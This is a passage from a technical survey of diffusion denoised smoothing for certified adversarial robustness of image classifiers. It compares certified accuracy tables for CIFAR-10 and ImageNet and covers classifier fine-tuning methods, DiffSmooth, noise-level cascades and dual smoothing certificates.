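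Most of the benefit doesn't require training on the extreme noise that image generation needs. Of the 12.2 points gained at σ = 0.5, training on three noise levels provides 8.0 and training on the continuous range from 0 to 1.0 provides another 3.5. Extending the range to near-total noise adds only 0.7, and at σ = 1.0 it lowers the score by 1.2. All seven models were trained on the same images, so outside data doesn't account for this part of the improvement.

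Training on many noise levels can't fully explain DDS's advantage, however. Lee's network was already trained on 20 noise levels, yet its CIFAR-10 system certified only 42% at radius 0.5, compared with 63% for DDS. The rest of the difference must come from a better denoising network, a better classifier, or both.

### The models behind the results

Neither the diffusion models nor the classifiers had any training aimed at certification. Carlini and colleagues used these four for their main results:

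| Benchmark | Part | Parameters | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model (Nichol and Dhariwal) | 50 million | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 87 million | ImageNet-21k, then CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet | Diffusion model (Dhariwal and Nichol) | 552 million | ImageNet-1k |
| ImageNet | BEiT-Large, also a transformer | 305 million | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k |

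BEiT-Large labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet validation photographs correctly. The ImageNet diffusion model is the unconditional version, which takes no class label as input and so can be used at test time, when the class is unknown. Each diffusion model was trained only on its own benchmark, but the classifiers also used outside images. The comparison table therefore marks DDS as using extra data, unlike almost all the competing methods.

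### How it compares

The ImageNet table gives certified accuracy in per cent, using each method's best noise level at each radius. The strongest earlier results come from three methods that train specially for smoothing. MACER trains a network to enlarge its certified radius, while Boosting and DRT combine several noise-trained networks. The last row gives the results when Xiao and colleagues reran DDS with the same models.

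| ImageNet | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Lee's denoiser | 41 | 24 | 11 | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best earlier method | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| DDS | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, rerun | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |

DDS is far ahead of the earlier denoisers at every radius where they have a score. It leads the specially trained methods by 14 points at radius 0.5 and by 10 at radius 1.0, but has no lead at larger radii. Carlini and colleagues claim in their text that DDS has the best results up to radius 2 and falls 7 points short at radius 3, but in their table DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and 10.3 points ahead at 3.0. With a sample of 1,000 images, the gaps at 1.5 and 2.0 could be due to chance.

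The rerun makes the middle of the table even less certain. Xiao and colleagues used 500 images and again 10,000 noisy copies per image, and measured 47.0% at radius 1.5. This is nearly nine points above the original figure, a larger gap than the choice of images would normally explain. On CIFAR-10 their rerun gave a lower figure than the original at radius 0.5, 56.2% against 63.0%. Both sets of measurements show the large lead at radius 0.5 on ImageNet and the deficit at radius 3, but a difference of a few points between those radii shouldn't carry much weight.

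DDS also keeps more of the classifier's clean accuracy, reaching 82.8% on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, while none of the earlier smoothing methods in the comparison exceeds 68%. Certifying larger radii still lowers accuracy substantially. Setting σ = 1.0 gives the 29.5% certified accuracy at radius 2, but it reduces clean accuracy to 60.0% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 50.0%, compared with 71.1% at a smaller σ.

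The margins are smaller on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv is a method that trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. The table lists one version of it separately because that version also used extra data.

| CIFAR-10 | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues' denoiser | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Lee's denoiser | 60 | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Best earlier method, no extra data | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
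| SmoothAdv with extra data | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| DDS | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

Without changes to its models, DDS leads clearly only at radius 0.25. At 0.5 it ties with SmoothAdv and needs some fine-tuning of the classifier to take the lead. At 1.0 it is almost eight points behind.

In Jeong and Shin's comparison on CIFAR-10, DDS outperformed noise-trained classifiers, closing the gap that Salman and colleagues had left open. This test is fairer than the headline tables, where the competing methods use different and mostly weaker networks. Jeong and Shin gave every method the same vision transformer, initialized from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on captioned images from the web. DDS beat Cohen and colleagues' original recipe, plain training on noisy images, at every noise level and radius they list. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, for example, its certified accuracy was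 50.6%, against 45.9% for plain training. Researchers still build on DDS. For example, Sun and colleagues used it to make the base classifiers in their 2025 work.

### Why the advantage fades at large radii

*DiffSmooth* reports that the robustness of DDS starts to fall quickly at a radius of about 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet. Certifying such radii requires heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that diffusion models then "hallucinate" features of another class instead of strengthening the faint signal of the correct one, which misleads the classifier.

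Their pictures support this better for the full reverse process than for the single pass that DDS uses, whose outputs they describe as blurred but mostly faithful. Jeong and Shin provide a more direct check by grouping the errors of DDS on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 according to the winning label's share of the votes. On 43.8% of test images, the system failed and no label won more than half the votes. On only 7.6% did a wrong label win a majority. So consistent hallucination, in which most noisy copies of a frog turn into the same wrong animal, accounts for about one failure in seven. Jeong and Shin trace some of these failures to misleading cues such as the background. The denoiser might still produce a different wrong object for each noisy copy, which would scatter the votes, but the votes would also scatter if the noise had removed the information needed to identify the object.

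Information lost to noise can't explain all of the lost accuracy either. At σ = 1.0, the EDM sampler raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy by 18 points from equally noisy images, so those images still contained information that the classifier couldn't use well in the one-shot output. On ImageNet, with the same 552-million-parameter diffusion model at σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 60.0% with BEiT-Large, while Jeong and Shin measured 30.6% with their CLIP-based transformer. The two classifiers differ by only 3.4 points on ordinary photographs, so a large part of the loss depends on how well the classifier tolerates denoised images.

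Hedayatnia and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, meaning that the classifier receives inputs unlike those it trained on. Substituting the definition of x_t into the one-shot formula gives

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε_θ),

with σ on the −1 to 1 scale. Any error in the noise estimate thus reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that denoised images moved steadily further from the originals as σ grew, both in Euclidean distance and on a perceptual measure. They attribute the shift to misestimated noise, which is true by the formula but easy to misread as a training failure. Even a perfect network outputs an average, and under heavy noise the average is a blur. A better-trained diffusion model could reduce the error but not remove it, which is a reason to adapt the classifier instead.

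At large radii, DDS can also certify fewer images than a classifier trained to predict consistently under noise. Certifying a large radius requires nearly all the noisy copies to receive the same prediction, and an ordinary classifier isn't trained specifically for that. In the comparison by Jeong and Shin at σ = 1.0, DDS certified 6.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2, and the plain noise-trained transformer certified 4.0%. A third version, whose training also penalised predictions that varied with the noise, certified 8.7%. At radius 0.5, that version certified 31.1% and DDS certified 32.5%.

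The 13.1% at radius 3 on ImageNet depends partly on the number of samples, since a test with 10,000 copies allows at most three votes for other classes at that radius. An image with a true vote share of 99.9% qualifies in theory, but it will usually fail because about ten of its copies will be classified differently. Cohen and colleagues' 12% at the same radius came from 100,000 copies. More samples would probably raise the DDS figure, but the published table doesn't show by how much.

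### What it costs to run

DDS uses one diffusion model for every noise level, so a user can try a new σ without training another network. Certification is slower, though, because each noisy copy has to go through both the diffusion model and the classifier. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes 121 seconds. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image with their smaller network on an older GPU. Certifying all 10,000 test images with DDS takes about 337 GPU-hours per noise level, or about 1,000 for all three levels. The EDM sampler, which makes 35 diffusion passes per copy, could increase the time per image to more than an hour.

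Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on ImageNet at a batch size of 32. At that rate, running 10,000 copies of one image would take over four hours, and certifying their 1,000 test images at one noise level would take about 4,200 GPU-hours. It seems more likely that 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, in which case certification would take about eight minutes per image and 130 GPU-hours in total.

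Prediction without a certificate takes much less compute. At the CIFAR-10 speed, a vote over 1,000 copies takes 1.2 seconds and a vote over 100 takes about an eighth of a second. Jeong and Shin suggest using as few as 100 copies and accepting more abstentions. But a user who wants a radius for each incoming image has to run the full number of copies each time.

*LipNeXt*, whose deterministic certificates need no sampling, calls the thousands or tens of thousands of passes per image prohibitive. That is hard to dispute for a live service that certifies every input. The paper also argues that a lower failure rate would require significantly more samples, but this objection is weaker. When all copies agree, the largest certifiable radius depends on α^(1/n), where α is the failure rate and n is the number of copies. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the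 number of copies needed for the same radius. For DDS on CIFAR-10, certification would take four minutes per image instead of two.

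## Fitting the classifier to denoised images

DDS combines a diffusion model and a classifier that were trained separately, so the classifier has to label denoised images that differ from the sharp photographs it was trained on. Several groups have reduced this mismatch by fine-tuning the classifier on the diffusion model's output. This raises certified accuracy most at the larger radii, where DDS had lost its lead, but it requires modifying the published classifier.

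### What the denoiser leaves behind

The denoised image equals the clean image plus a residual, which is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by σ = √((1 − α_t)/α_t) on the −1 to 1 scale. The error in the noise estimate shrinks as the noise gets stronger. For example, when the input is almost pure noise, a network can estimate ε nearly perfectly by returning its input. The residual still grows with σ. If an ideal denoiser did better on very noisy images than on slightly noisy ones, adding noise to a slightly noisy image before denoising would improve the result, which contradicts the denoiser being ideal. The growth levels off only when the noise hides the image completely and x̂ is the average of all training images.

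Some denoised images still show the right object, though less sharply, and a classifier can learn to recognise it. In others the object has disappeared or become something else, so the original label is no longer correct. Jang, Kim and colleagues call these hallucinated images in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024). It isn't obvious how to train on this mixture. Plain fine-tuning treats all denoised images alike, Jang and colleagues leave out those the classifier gets wrong, and Hedayatnia and colleagues make the images harder.

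### Fine-tuning on every denoised image

Carlini and colleagues tried the simplest remedy on CIFAR-10. They added noise to the training images, denoised them with the frozen diffusion model, and trained the classifier to give each result its original label. With F_y(x̂) for the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label y, the loss is

L_CE = E[−log F_y(x̂)].

This resembles Salman and colleagues' stability loss, but it changes the classifier instead of the denoiser, and its target is the true label instead of the classifier's own answer. Hedayatnia and colleagues explain why lowering it should help the smoothed classifier. By Jensen's inequality,

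−log E[F_y(x̂)] ≤ E[−log F_y(x̂)].

The left side is the loss of a classifier that averages its predicted probabilities over all noisy copies, which closely resembles taking the majority vote. The training loss on the right is an upper bound on the loss on the left.

Fine-tuning raised the vision transformer's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%. It helped the Wide-ResNet more, since the transformer already handled denoised images better. The extra training uses only CIFAR-10 images, and Carlini and colleagues say it takes negligible computation compared with training the two original models. They concede that the system is then not strictly off-the-shelf. The diffusion model is still used unchanged, but the defender now needs the classifier's weights, which rules out commercial services that only return predictions.

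### Leaving out the failures

Jang and colleagues call their method FT-CADIS, short for Fine-Tuning with Confidence-Aware Denoised Image Selection. For each training image x with label y, it works as follows:

1. Make M noisy copies and denoise each one in a single pass. M is 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.
2. Keep the denoised images that the classifier currently labels y, and treat the rest as hallucinated.
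3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the kept images only. If there are none, use the denoised image with the highest score for y.
4. If the classifier labelled all M images correctly, search near each one for a small change that pushes the prediction as far as possible from the average prediction over the M images. Add the largest deviation to the loss.

Written out, the loss is L_SCE + λL_MAdv, where λ sets the balance and

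L_SCE = (1/M) Σ −log F_y(x̂ᵢ), summed over the kept images,

L_MAdv = the largest KL(F(x′), ŷ) over all i and all x′ within a distance ρ of x̂ᵢ.

Here ŷ is the average of the M predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. L_MAdv is zero unless all M labels are correct.

The program repeats the selection in step 2 throughout training because a classifier not yet trained on denoised images rejects many good ones at first. The fallback in step 3 addresses the same problem. The selection is still only a proxy for detecting hallucination, since the classifier may mislabel an image that shows the right object, and step 2 then discards a useful example.

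On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned all 86 million weights of the same kind of vision transformer that DDS used. On ImageNet, they started from an 87-million-parameter transformer whose pretraining included LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. They trained only 0.9 million parameters using LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. Fine-tuning took about 8 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10 and 51 hours on four larger GPUs for ImageNet. Training all the ImageNet weights took a third longer.

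They used the same σ for fine-tuning and certification, so each noise level needs its own fine-tuning run and classifier. This loses some of the convenience of DDS, although one diffusion model still works for every noise level. Fine-tuning takes much less time than certification. Jang and colleagues report that certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about nine minutes. If that is the time on one GPU, certifying the whole test set takes 1,500 GPU-hours, nearly fifty times as long as fine-tuning.

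On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS certified 68.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 39.9% at radius 1.0, which is 5.4 and 7.8 points more than DDS with an unmodified classifier. It matched the best specially trained methods at radius 1.0 but was about seven points behind them at 1.5. On ImageNet, it certified 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 45.8% at 1.5 and 39.4% at 2.0. It improved on the original DDS results by under one point at radius 0.5 and almost ten at 2.0, with a classifier less than a third of the size. The two ImageNet classifiers were pretrained differently, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is better evidence for the fine-tuning itself.

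Jang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0.

| Fine-tuning | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, on every denoised image | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| FT-CADIS without the selection in step 3 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Full FT-CADIS | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| FT-CADIS without the all-correct condition in step 4 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

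Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning comes from the adversarial search. At radius 1.0, the search adds 3.1 points, and leaving out hallucinated images adds another 1.3, which could be chance on a sample of 1,000 images. Leaving them out also lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, which fits poorly with Jang and colleagues' argument that training on hallucinated images makes a classifier generalise worse.

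The all-correct condition is essential. Without it, certified accuracy is about 10% at every radius, the same as for a classifier that predicts one class for every CIFAR-10 image. Jang and colleagues attribute the failure to adversarial images that no longer show the original object. The target ŷ may also contribute, because it rewards predictions for agreeing with one another whether or not they are correct, and predicting the same class every time gives perfect agreement.

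### Making the noise harder

Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise produces too few of the bad estimates that a classifier needs to withstand. They therefore look for noise that makes the classifier fail. Ideally, they would choose the classifier's weights φ to minimise

E[max over ε of −log F_y(x̂(ε))],

where x̂(ε) is the denoised image that results from noise ε. The full maximum is too hard to compute, so the training loop moves a short distance uphill from random noise:

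1. Draw Gaussian noise ε, add it to the training image at the chosen noise level, and denoise the result in one pass.
2. Compute the classification loss and its gradient with respect to ε.
3. Change every value of ε by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss. The step is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.
4. Add the altered noise to the original image, denoise again, and train the classifier to give the result the label y.

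Before training, the loop can repeat steps 1 to 3 with the altered noise, and an optional limit keeps the noise near its starting point. On MNIST, the limit did not consistently help, and extra repetitions tended to improve results at larger radii but worsen them at smaller ones. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a single update to save time.

Hedayatnia and colleagues present this as preparation for errors in the noise estimate, but it is also a form of adversarial training. The noisy copy is x + σε, so adding Δ to the noise produces the same copy as adding σΔ to the image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a step of 0.1 in every value is equivalent to an attack of length 2.8, well beyond the 1.6 that the system can certify from 10,000 samples. FT-CADIS uses a similar search but alters the image after denoising, so it needs gradients only through the classifier. Each update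 in their method also needs gradients through the diffusion model, which is much larger than the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe the method as much faster than retraining the denoiser but give no training times.

They used the CIFAR-10 training images to fine-tune a ResNet-110 and the ImageNet training images to fine-tune BEiT-v2, an 87-million-parameter transformer. The diffusion models stayed unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at the best noise level for each radius.

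| Benchmark | Classifier | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unchanged | 45.2 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned with random noise | 57.0 | 42.8 | 30.2 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 27.2 |
| ImageNet | Unchanged | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned with random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

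At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the figures are 13%, 22% and 29%. The ImageNet test used only 100 photographs, so adversarial noise beats random noise by six photographs at radius 0.5 and one at radius 2.0. Those differences would be weak evidence alone, but the CIFAR-10 results and the adversarial search in FT-CADIS support the same conclusion.

Comparisons are safest within this table. The ResNet-110 fine-tuned with random noise reached 42.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, while Carlini and colleagues obtained about 36% from much larger networks with the same kind of fine-tuning. The choice of 500 test images is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so differences in training probably matter too.

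### Other ways to fit the two networks together

A single classifier can sometimes handle several noise levels. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one to do this, using a second network to choose the σ for each training image. Fine-tuning raised the system's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 from 40.4% to 48.0%. One round was usually enough, and further rounds added little for the extra computation.

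Recent work has continued in both directions, adapting either the classifier or the denoiser. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes an empirical defence that cleans attacked images with a score model and trains the classifier on the original images together with cleaned versions of them. It provides no smoothing certificate. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead trains a small denoiser of about 10 million parameters for a fixed image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numerical features. Besides reconstruction error, the training loss contains

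1 − E[cos(f(D(x + ε)), f(x))],

where f is the encoder and D the denoiser. The loss is small when the features of the denoised and clean images point in the same direction. This is close to the stability loss, with features in place of labels, and it leaves the encoder off-the-shelf.

### Tasks beyond classification

Denoised images also cause problems for models that do more than name an object, such as segmentation models, which label every pixel. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) extend the certificate to segmentation, using a diffusion model as the denoiser. The medical version takes a separate vote for each pixel and abstains where there is no clear enough majority. The guarantee applies to each pixel separately. A joint guarantee for the whole region would hold with much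 lower confidence, because the chances of error add up.

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured how much denoising lowers performance on four tasks. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, in three sizes, and trained a small output network for each task. They denoised images with the ImageNet diffusion model from DDS at timesteps 10 and 396, which correspond to σ of about 0.02 and 1.0 on that model's schedule. The table gives the results for the largest encoder on unattacked images.

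| Task | Measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy, % | 97.5 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| Segmentation | Mean overlap, % | 76.9 | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Depth estimation | Error, lower is better | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Image retrieval | Mean average precision, % | 88.9 | 88.6 | 66.5 |

Low noise does almost no harm, but high noise increases the depth error by 57% and lowers the other three scores by 14% to 25%. Belousov and colleagues report drops of 14% to 33% on those three tasks across all encoder sizes, although the largest drop in their listed scores is 27%. Larger encoders start with higher scores on most tasks but lose about the same percentage. The experiments didn't include fine-tuning on denoised images, so they don't show how much of the loss it could recover.

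The attacks could change each colour value by up to 3/255. Without a defence, the standard gradient attack, PGD, reduced the smallest encoder's classification accuracy from 94.9% to zero. Low-noise denoising restored accuracy to 46.3% when the attacker ignored the denoiser, but it fell back to zero when the attacker included the denoiser in the search. Another attack, SIA, which randomly resizes, shifts or flips the image during the search, reduced accuracy to 2.2% even when the attacker ignored the denoiser.

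High noise gave much better protection. Accuracy stayed near 79% against attacks that ignored the denoiser, compared with 80.6% on unattacked images. Attacks computed through the high-noise denoiser at every step did the most damage to the high-noise defence, cutting its accuracy to between 64.5% and 67.0%, though they barely affected an undefended encoder. These results contradict Belousov and colleagues' own claim that such attacks become ineffective whatever the defence.

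These tests measure resistance to particular attacks and include no certified radii. A certificate would not have covered the strongest allowed perturbations. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by 3/255 gives a perturbation of length 4.6, while smoothing at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8.

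## Changing the vote and the certificate

Besides fine-tuning the networks, researchers have changed how the system adds noise, labels each noisy copy, or turns the votes into a radius. The original theorem covers some of these changes, but others need a new proof.

### What the original bound leaves open

If a base classifier gives the winning label to 90% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies a radius of 0.64. Their proof uses a classifier with a flat decision boundary to show that no larger radius can be certified from the 90% alone.

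A larger radius has to come from a higher vote share from the base classifier, a known property of that classifier that rules out the flat cut, or a different way of adding noise, which changes what the vote share implies. A more precise estimate of the vote share would help only a little in this example. With 10,000 copies, the confidence bound lowers the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.61, so a perfect estimate would recover only about 0.03.

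Several of the new proofs use the same bound in another form. For each class c, let p_c(x) be its share of the votes, and define its margin as

h_c(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x)).

The margin is positive when the class has more than half the votes. Rearranging the worst-case formula shows that moving the image by a distance d changes every class's margin by at most d, which the SmoothAdv paper proved. The original certificate follows, since an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.64 to bring a margin of 0.64 down to zero. This form is useful when a system holds several votes, because it limits how fast each one can change.

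### Voting within each noisy copy

DensePure, the method of Xiao and colleagues, keeps the theorem and replaces the base classifier, so the certificate needs no new assumption. For each noisy copy, the new classifier runs the reverse diffusion process several times with different random seeds, classifies every result, and returns the most common label, which counts as one vote in the outer procedure.

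The inner vote removes some of the randomness that the reverse process adds. Suppose that, for every noisy copy, 70% of the reverse runs lead to the right label and the rest to a single wrong one. A single run gives a vote share of 0.70 and a radius of 0.52σ. A majority of five runs is right 83.7% of the time, which raises the radius to 0.98σ. But if only 40% of the runs are right, the majority of five is right 31.7% of the time. The inner vote strengthens whichever label is already ahead, and it can't undo the damage that the smoothing noise did to the copy.

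*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects on 250 ImageNet photographs. At σ = 1.5, going from one run to five raised DensePure's certified accuracy at radius zero from 40.0% to 45.6%, but lowered the share of images whose most common label was right, whether or not the procedure abstained, from 58.0% to 55.2%. DDS certified 38.4% at that noise level. At σ = 1.0, DDS certified 62.0% and DensePure with five runs 61.6%, so the extra computation didn't help there. Both methods used BEiT-Large, so outside data doesn't explain the difference between them.

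The computation takes a long time because the diffusion model is slow. On ImageNet, *DiffSmooth* reports that denoising 10,000 copies of one image, with a single pass per copy, takes 553 seconds, while classifying them with a ResNet-50 takes 11 seconds. At that speed, five runs of ten steps each would take almost eight hours per image.

### Adding noise again after denoising

*DiffSmooth* uses its extra computation on the classifier instead. It denoises each noisy copy once, then makes m versions of the result by adding fresh, weaker noise to each. A classifier trained with noise processes all m versions, and the label with the highest average probability becomes that copy's vote. The main experiments use m = 21.

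The radius still comes from the noise added to the original image, and the second round only helps the classifier vote consistently. A classifier trained on noisy images is less suited to denoised ones, which have lost the noise. The first rows of the table show how much this matters. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image except in the last row.

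| Classifier | Method | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50 | DDS, ordinary classifier | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-50 | DDS, noise-trained classifier | 40.6 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| BEiT-Large | Noise-trained, no denoiser | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
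| BEiT-Large | DDS, ordinary classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT-Large | DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| BEiT-Large | DiffSmooth, 2,000 copies, m = 5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 | – |

Putting a denoiser in front of the noise-trained ResNet-50 makes it perform worse, but adding a second round of noise more than reverses the loss. The second round also hurts when used without the diffusion model. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, adding it directly to the noisy copies cut certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 23.8%, because it only made them noisier.

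The method in the last row makes the same number of classifier calls as DDS with a fifth of the diffusion passes. It keeps most of the gain at radii 0.5 and 1.0, but drops 13 points at 1.5 because of the sampling ceiling. With 2,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.35, so only the less accurate system at σ = 1.0 can reach 1.5.

The size of DiffSmooth's lead depends on which DDS figures are used, and the table uses the original ones. Against the higher figures from Xiao and colleagues' rerun, full DiffSmooth leads by about three points at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and about six at larger radii, while the version that makes the same number of classifier calls as DDS matches it at radius 1.0 and trails it at 1.5.

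Increasing the number of local copies from one to 21 raised certification time from 564 to 776 seconds per image on ImageNet, and from 97 to 240 seconds on CIFAR-10. Those times are for ResNets. The increase would be larger for BEiT-Large, which takes much longer to run than a ResNet-50.

On CIFAR-10, DiffSmooth with a SmoothAdv-trained ResNet-110 and no outside data reached a certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 41.2% at 1.0. The same kind of classifier reached 57.2% and 37.6% without the diffusion model. DiffSmooth's figures rose to 65.6% and 43.6% with a SmoothAdv classifier that also trained on outside unlabelled images. The ImageNet ResNet-50 used no outside images, unlike BEiT-Large.

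Shpilevskiy and colleagues object that DiffSmooth makes much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing, which they consider risky against an attacker. The certified radii don't depend on these extra assumptions, since DiffSmooth counts votes and computes the radius exactly as Cohen and colleagues do. The objection does apply to the accompanying theory, which assumes a bound on the score of the noisy images and concludes that denoised images stay near the originals. Even with that assumption, the conclusion is weak, because one term in the distance bound is at least σ√d, where d is the number of colour values in the image, and the smoothing noise typically has this length already. The evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

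### Trying several noise levels in turn

A single noise level forces a choice between small and large radii. Jeong and Shin avoid choosing in advance by using a cascade of noise levels. The system first takes a vote at σ = 1.0 and returns the winning label if it has more than half the votes. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5, then 0.25, and abstains if no level produces a majority.

Cohen and colleagues' certificate for the level where the cascade stops is no longer enough. An attacker could leave that vote intact and push a wrong label above one half at a higher noise level, which would stop the cascade early. The radius is therefore the smaller of two distances:

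- the margin of the returned label at the level where the cascade stopped, and
- the shortest distance at which any other label could reach a majority at a higher noise level.

A wrong label with share p at noise level σ′ can't reach a majority until the image has moved at least σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − p). Suppose that frog gets 45% of the votes and cat gets 40% at σ = 1.0, and that frog gets 90% at σ = 0.5. The second vote alone would certify a radius of 0.64. But cat could reach a majority at σ = 1.0 after a move of 0.25, so the cascade can certify only 0.25.

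The geometric argument is sound, but the statistics don't quite guarantee the stated failure rate of α = 0.001. The upper bounds for the other labels use Goodman's intervals, which are a large-sample approximation, unlike the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. Jeong and Shin also divide α by the number of levels tried before the cascade stops. This limits the chance of error at each stopping point to α, but the three stopping points together allow up to 3α. Dividing α by three from the start would fix the second problem and barely change the radii.

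Compared with ordinary DDS at σ = 1.0, the noisiest single system, the cascade raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 30.6% to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.6%. But it did worse than ordinary DDS at σ = 0.5 at smaller radii, certifying 42.4% rather than 52.2% at radius 0.5 and 26.6% rather than 38.6% at radius 1.0. The cascade does better than the σ = 0.5 system only on unperturbed images and at radii too large for that system to certify.

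This weakness comes from the stopping rule. If a label wins 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the cascade stops with a radius of at most 0.13, even when a nearly unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 would have certified 0.8. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% didn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, it increased clean accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but cut certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

A confident mistake at high noise also stops the cascade before it reaches the more accurate levels. On CIFAR-10, cascading cut the share of images without any majority from 43.8% to 5.0%, but nearly doubled the share on which a wrong label won, from 7.6% to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tuned the diffusion model through the frozen classifier, using two loss terms. One rewards correct predictions. The other applies when two noisy copies of an image receive the same wrong label, and pushes their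 predictions apart so that the system abstains instead. With both terms, the cascade's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. Fine-tuning took about a day and a half on one A100 for CIFAR-10 and four days on eight older GPUs for ImageNet.

The cascade took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing on the CIFAR-10 test set, and an image that goes through all three levels takes three times as long. The cascade and the DDS systems in these comparisons use the same CLIP-based classifier, so they rely on the same outside data.

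### Choosing a noise level for each image

Another option is to predict the best noise level from the image itself, but an attacker may change the prediction. The vote at x might use σ = 0.25 and the vote at x + δ might use σ = 1.0, while the original theorem applies only when both votes use the same noise level. Some earlier methods handled this by storing the noise levels assigned to previous test images and reusing them for nearby images, which made their answers depend on which images had arrived before.

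Sun and colleagues solve the problem with a second certificate. Their dual smoothing first runs a smoothed classifier whose "labels" are the allowed noise levels, for example 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certificate gives a radius R_σ within which the chosen level can't change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that level and gives an ordinary radius R_c. The final radius is

R = min(R_σ, R_c).

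The proof is short. The noise level is constant inside R_σ, so the system behaves exactly like ordinary smoothing there. Sun and colleagues have also formalised their proofs in Lean, software that checks every step. Each certificate gets half of α, so the chance that either fails is at most α, whether or not the failures are related. Splitting α barely reduces the certified radius. With 100,000 copies at σ = 1.0 and an observed vote share of 99%, the radius is 2.288 instead of 2.290.

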